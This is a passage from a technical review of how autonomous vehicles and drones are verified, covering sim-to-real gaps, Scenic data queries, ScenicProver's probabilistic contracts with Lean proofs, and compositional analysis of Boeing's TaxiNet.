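If the gap were small and known, engineers could carry a guarantee over to the real car. For example, if the real car were never more than 1 metre from its simulated position and the pedestrian were in the same place, a simulated distance of more than 3.5 metres would guarantee a real distance of more than 2.5 metres. At GoMentum, the worst deviations were 5 or more, and none of the seven tests had a simulated margin above 3.5 metres. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation could find relevant tests but was not yet accurate enough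 to support guarantees about the real car on its own.

Their four comparisons don't separate the effects of sensors from those of vehicle dynamics. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated them using a small-scale car on indoor tracks. They ran matching tests in pure simulation, with a real car receiving simulated sensor data, with a real car whose real sensor data contained virtual obstacles, and with everything real. Differences in sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than differences in vehicle dynamics. The tests with virtual obstacles in real sensor data came closest to reality. On a track like GoMentum, this setup would have a real car react to a pedestrian who exists only in its sensor data. However, results from a small car indoors may not carry over to a full-size car at a junction.

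Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a gap can mislead engineers in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. A simulator that is too benign gives false confidence, and one that produces failures that would not happen in reality causes false alarms. The near miss in the supposedly safe test at GoMentum is an example of false confidence. The three clean runs of the unsafe tests may indicate false alarms in the simulation, or the dummy may have started at a slightly different moment. Of the 235 studies of the gap that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 76% tried to reduce it, but only 61 combined different kinds of measurement, such as the accuracy of sensor data and the resulting safety of the car. There is still little evidence about which discrepancies change the outcome of a test.

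### Finding simulated failures in real recordings

Repeating every simulated failure on a track would be far too slow. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, including Fremont, 2021) proposes looking for the same situation in data that cars have already recorded. If a perception system fails in a simulated scenario, engineers retrieve real images that match the Scenic program and run the system on them. If it fails again, the problem is probably real, but if it handles them well, the simulator's images may have caused the original failure.

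The search uses labels, which list the position, heading and type of each object in an image. An image matches if the program could have generated its labelled scene. For example, if a program places a second car 20 to 40 metres ahead, an image with a car 30 metres ahead matches, even if it also contains a cyclist the program doesn't mention, but an image whose only other car is 45 metres ahead does not.

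Some programs refer to things that no label records, such as a random point on the kerb from which the program positions two cars. In these cases, the algorithm translates the relevant part of the program into equations and inequalities, and a solver looks for a point consistent with both positions. Checking a few features at a time keeps these problems small. If the solver's answers are correct, the algorithm provably returns exactly the matching labels.

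Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on 700 images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, with five scenarios. Three people searched the same images by hand, and a match counted only if all three had chosen it, which left 49. The algorithm found all of these and 20 more, of which 12 were correct and 8 were wrong because of errors in the labels. In one case, the label put a pedestrian in the junction when the image showed them on the pavement. The algorithm took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario, while a person needed about an hour for all five, so it saved labour more than time.

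That version handled only still scenes. In *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) extended the method to events over time, such as a car following its lane and then changing lane to avoid a stationary vehicle. The algorithm turns each behaviour in the program into a state machine, a diagram of possible actions and the conditions for switching between them. A recording matches if the program could have produced the labelled actions over a chosen number of consecutive time steps.

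On 20 short videos, the algorithm was right about 16, compared with 12 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 9 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5. It took a fraction of a second, while the models took several seconds or more. The comparison was uneven because the algorithm received labels, while the models had to interpret the video. Both models are from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. The algorithm's mistakes came from wrong labels, such as when a car's labelled action flipped between a left and a right turn. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the recording but exponentially with the number of objects in the program, and with eight objects it exceeded the 10-second limit.

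Both studies tested the search, but neither used it for its purpose, which is to check whether a failure found in simulation recurs in matching recordings. The method also requires recordings that contain the situation. None of the 700 images showed a car cutting in from the right, although engineers can at least learn from an empty result what data to collect. A search can use only the features in the labels. The nuScenes labels in the first study did not include a car's model or colour, both of which affected SqueezeDet's mistake, so a search of that data could not have singled out the images most likely to reproduce the mistake.

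## Combining proofs, tests and assumptions in ScenicProver

When a VerifAI search finds no failure, engineers still do not know how often the system fails, because a guided search does not sample the scenario fairly. In their 2025 survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu, Seshia and colleagues call the lack of formal guarantees the main disadvantage of simulation.

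Independent random draws from the scenario do support a guarantee, though only a statistical one. Suppose the system satisfies its specification with probability q in a random run. The chance that n runs all pass is qⁿ. If q were below (1 − c)^(1/n), that chance would be below 1 − c. After n clean runs, engineers can therefore state with confidence c that

q ≥ (1 − c)^(1/n)

For 1,000 clean runs and 99.9% confidence, the bound is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 99.3%. The 99.9% confidence means that engineers who always calculate the bound this way will get a false one at most once in a thousand times. If some runs fail, a standard formula called the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a lower bound instead. Very low failure rates take many more tests to show. At the same confidence, engineers need about 6.9 million clean runs to show that a system fails less than once in a million runs.

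*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026), which Fremont and Seshia co-wrote, combines such tests with proofs and assumptions. The tool implements the 2021 proposal to reason about one component at a time, with a Scenic program as the environment model.

### The braking example

One car follows another and must always stay more than 5 metres behind it. A radar, a laser and a camera each measure the gap, and a median filter passes on the middle reading. A safety filter overrides the normal speed controller and brakes fully whenever the gap looks too short.

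Vin and colleagues split the car into perception, control and an actuator, which carries out the braking commands. The perception contract guarantees a distance reading accurate to within 10 centimetres. The control contract guarantees a full braking command when the reading is too short, and the actuator contract guarantees that this command slows the car by a set amount at the next time step or stops it. The contract for the whole car assumes that it starts at rest with a large enough gap, and that the lead car never slows faster than the car behind can under full braking. It therefore does not cover a lead car that hits a wall.

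A contract is a pair (A, G), and a run satisfies it if the assumptions A imply the guarantee G. A run that breaks the assumptions satisfies the contract automatically, so a high probability of satisfying the contract means little if its assumptions rarely hold.

The verification also requires a proof that the three component contracts together imply the contract for the car. A program called Pacti handles the simpler steps of this proof automatically. The last step involves nonlinear arithmetic with rounding, which is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every statement in it. The researchers therefore proved that step themselves in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

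The proof relies on *LeanLTL*, a library that Vin and Miller (2025) developed with Fremont. Linear temporal logic, the usual formal language for "always" and "eventually", treats each condition only as true or false. If a distance falls by at least 1 at every step until it reaches zero, it must eventually drop below 100, but the basic logic cannot express why. LeanLTL allows arithmetic inside the formulas. In one example, a number starts at 5 and is squared at every step, and the task is to prove that it never falls below 5. The user tells Lean to use induction, which requires showing that the claim is true at the start and that if n is at least 5, so is n². Lean's automatic routines then check the inequality.

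### Three kinds of evidence

ScenicProver accepts tests, proofs and assumptions as evidence for a contract. For tests, it draws random runs from the Scenic program, simulates them and calculates the lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. This works for any component, including a black box. A Lean proof establishes that the contract holds in every run, so that probability is 1. But the tool can translate only a small part of Scenic into Lean, mainly arithmetic without loops, which suits a filter or a simple controller much better than a large neural network.

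For an assumption, the engineer enters a probability and a confidence. These may come from a sensor maker's guarantee or from tests done elsewhere, or they may be placeholders for evidence the engineer has yet to collect. The braking example uses all three kinds.

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Within 10 cm if the lead car is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumption |
| Laser | Within 10 cm in good weather | Assumption |
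| Median filter | Passes on the middle reading | Lean proof |
| Perception in all other conditions | Within 10 cm | Simulation |
| Speedometer | Correct speed | Assumption |
| Safety filter | Full braking when the reading is too short | Lean proof |
| Actuator | Full braking slows the car by a set amount | Assumption (99%, at 99.9% confidence) |

The tool prints the complete argument as an assurance case, a tree that links the guarantee for the whole car to each proof, test and assumption behind it. This lets a critic see that nobody measured the actuator's 99% figure.

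### Combining the probabilities

Suppose one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂. They fail in at most 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂ of runs. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so the two shares add up. Both contracts hold in the remaining runs, which gives

p = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and c = c₁ × c₂

In the braking example, the perception contract holds with probability at least 95.59% and the actuator contract with at least 99%, each at 99.9% confidence. Both therefore hold with probability at least 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%, at a confidence of 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%. A proved contract has probability 1 and lowers neither the combined probability nor the confidence. Uncertainty adds up quickly, however, so with ten components at 99% each, the guarantee is only 90%.

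The rule for probabilities holds even when failures are related, as when heavy rain both blinds the laser and weakens the brakes. Multiplying the confidences, however, requires independent evidence, meaning that an unlucky result in one set of tests doesn't make an unlucky result in another more likely. Vin and colleagues assume this throughout. The assumption barely affects the result here, because adding the two 0.1% chances of error, which doesn't require independence, also gives a confidence of 99.8%. A shared mistake would matter much more. If the Scenic program models rain wrongly, every test based on it has the same error, and neither formula accounts for that.

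### Testing only where the proof does not apply

The researchers introduced an operation called weak merge, which joins two contracts for the same component under different conditions. For the car's perception, the first contract covers scenes with good weather and a lead car at least 1.8 metres wide. Under the assumptions, the radar and laser are both accurate to within 10 centimetres in these scenes. Because two of the three readings are that accurate, the middle one must be too, whatever the camera reports. The second contract covers all other scenes.

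ScenicProver draws a scene and checks the weather and the width of the lead car. If the first contract applies, it counts the run as a success without simulating it; otherwise it simulates the run. It then calculates one bound from all the runs. The method saves time only when the starting scene is enough to decide whether the proof applies. If the condition were that the wind never exceeds a limit, and the wind changed unpredictably during the simulation, the tool would have to simulate the run anyway.

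In the braking study, 35% of cases needed no tests. After 8 hours of simulation, the bound for the whole car was 94.59% at 99.8% confidence. What Vin and colleagues call testing the system as a monolith gave a bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. That comparison tested perception in all conditions but used the same proofs and assumptions for everything else, so it was not purely a test of the whole car. An appendix gives the counts, which exclude runs that the tool rejected.

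| | Perception tested in all conditions | Proof used where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Successes counted without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Observed success rate | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

Most of the 3-point gain comes from the higher success rate, and only about half a point from the narrower statistical margin. The higher success rate is puzzling, because both analyses used the same Scenic program and the same guarantee. If the sensor assumptions hold, every failure comes from the conditions without a proof. Those conditions made up about 66% of the runs and failed 5.4% of the time, so testing in all conditions should have produced about 128 failures (3.6%). It produced 220, far more than chance would explain, and the appendix doesn't explain the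 difference. Without an explanation, the braking result is poor evidence of how much the method helps, and so is the researchers' related claim that 15 minutes of their analysis beat 8 hours of the alternative.

The drone study is more convincing. A simulated quadrotor flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, but move closer to either whenever it is far enough away. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The researchers proved the contracts for the controllers and the median filter. They assumed that the position estimates are accurate to 30 centimetres when satellite reception is good and horizontal wind is no more than 6 metres per second. They also assumed that the drone follows its commands closely enough within similar wind limits.

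All these conditions held in 53% of scenes, which needed no tests. Neither analysis found a failure, so both bounds come from the formula for runs without failures. Testing the whole drone for 8 hours produced 1,752 successful runs and a lower bound of 99.61% on the success rate. In the same time, the combined analysis simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 as successes, and the total of 3,718 gave a bound of 99.81%. Both bounds have a confidence of 99.9%. The largest failure rate consistent with the evidence thus fell by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

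If proofs cover a share s of the scenes and no test fails, each simulated run counts as 1/(1 − s) runs. At 53% coverage, each run counts as about two. At the drone study's pace, one computer would need about 3.6 years to complete 6.9 million runs without a failure, and the proofs would reduce that to 1.7 years. A hundredfold reduction would require proofs that cover 99% of the scenes. The method's benefit therefore depends mainly on how far engineers can extend the proved conditions.

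### Proofs written by AI

The researchers spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote proofs of similar complexity for the drone in a few minutes. This removes much of the labour that has made formal proof unattractive to engineers.

In principle, the soundness of a Lean proof doesn't depend on who writes it. ScenicProver generates the theorem from the contract, so the author supplies only the reasoning. Lean's kernel, its core proof-checking program, then checks every step against the rules of logic. Even an author who doesn't understand the drone at all can't get a false theorem accepted, though they may fail to produce a proof.

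This argument depends on a correct kernel and on a theorem that expresses what the engineers meant. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can confirm that a statement has been proved but not that it is the intended one, so a valid proof about a badly written contract is useless. It also puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones, and for these it recommends a tool called comparator, which compares the theorem with a trusted copy and can recheck the proof with several independently written kernels. ScenicProver instead checks proofs through Lean's ordinary interactive interface, which Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes as less safe than checking against a separate specification.

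This danger has arisen in practice. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report. The bug could defeat even comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), although one independent checker did not share it. Six days earlier, the developers had fixed a different kernel bug, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits to a person working with an AI model.

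Exploiting such bugs takes specially constructed code, so the drone proofs are unlikely to rely on them by accident. Rechecking the proofs with up-to-date independent checkers would take little effort. The contracts and the assumed sensor guarantees deserve more scrutiny, because no proof checker can test them.

### Assumed sensors and simulated surroundings

Neither case study uses a trained network for perception. The simulated sensors take the true distance or position from the simulator and add errors that follow a formula. Fremont and his co-authors proposed the approach because a network's errors follow no known formula, and the case studies avoid that problem. ScenicProver could test a real network as a black box, but the studies don't show how good the resulting bound would be.

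The guarantees behind the untested 35% and 53% are also assumptions, treated as certain. A real manufacturer would more likely promise accuracy in perhaps 99.9% of cases, and the combination rule would subtract the remaining 0.1%. The drone's advantage over ordinary testing is 0.2 percentage points, so one such subtraction would cancel half of it. Vin and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable and suggest that outside tests, for example in a wind tunnel, could support them.

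The bounds hold only for the simulator, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. At GoMentum, that gap was too large for simulation to support guarantees about the real car. Even within the simulator, the braking bound may be pessimistic, because it treats any distance error above 10 centimetres as a failure, and many such errors would never bring the cars within 5 metres of each other.

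The researchers say they simplified both studies to illustrate the tool. They plan to apply it to a real system and to add methods for analysing neural networks, automatic provers that produce checkable proofs, and ways of deriving component contracts from the requirements for the whole system.

### Measuring the errors of a real network

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) start with an actual network, Boeing's TaxiNet. They divide a journey into stages, each with one environment condition and a fixed number of time steps. They call these stages scenarios, but Scenic uses that word differently. For each condition, they run the network on labelled images and count how often it gives each estimate for each true position and heading. TaxiNet put the heading in the correct one of three ranges 91% of the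 time in bright images and 54% of the time in dark ones.

These frequencies replace the camera and the network in the analysis. Together with the controller and a model of the aircraft's motion, they form a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The table has 15 states, one for each combination of five position ranges and three heading ranges, plus an error state for an aircraft more than 8 metres off the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. Multiplying the tables for successive stages gives the probability of an error over the whole journey.

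For an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight, the worst-case error probability was 3.0% over two bright stages of 20 steps each, 32% when the second stage was dark, and 55% when both were dark. A single table for the pooled images gave 31%, which hid how well the system worked in good light.

Their method can also cover conditions in an unknown order. Suppose an aircraft that starts any stage within some set of acceptable conditions has an error probability of at most ε in that stage, and ends it within the same set if no error occurs. Then after k stages, in any order, the error probability is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With bright stages only and ε = 1%, this gives at most 9.6% after ten stages. For any mixture of bright and dark stages, the smallest ε they report is 30.6%, which gives an almost useless bound of 97% after ten stages. In a second study, of a small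 simulated race car, they proved an error probability of zero for any number of straight sections, but left turns made the bounds very weak.

ScenicProver's bounds, by contrast, apply to one fixed distribution of conditions. Its tests run the full simulation, in which an error can persist, whereas Watson and colleagues assume that the distribution of estimates depends only on the current condition and state. A real network that misreads a shadow will probably misread it again in the next image, and repeated errors in one direction steer an aircraft further off course than errors that cancel out. Watson and colleagues advise taking their error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models are highly simplified. They also treat the measured frequencies as exact, whereas ScenicProver accounts for the limited number of tests.

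ScenicProver could use a trained network's error rate, measured on images and adjusted for sampling error, as an assumption with a stated probability and confidence. The argument would then include the network, but the guarantee would apply only where the images are representative of what the camera will see.
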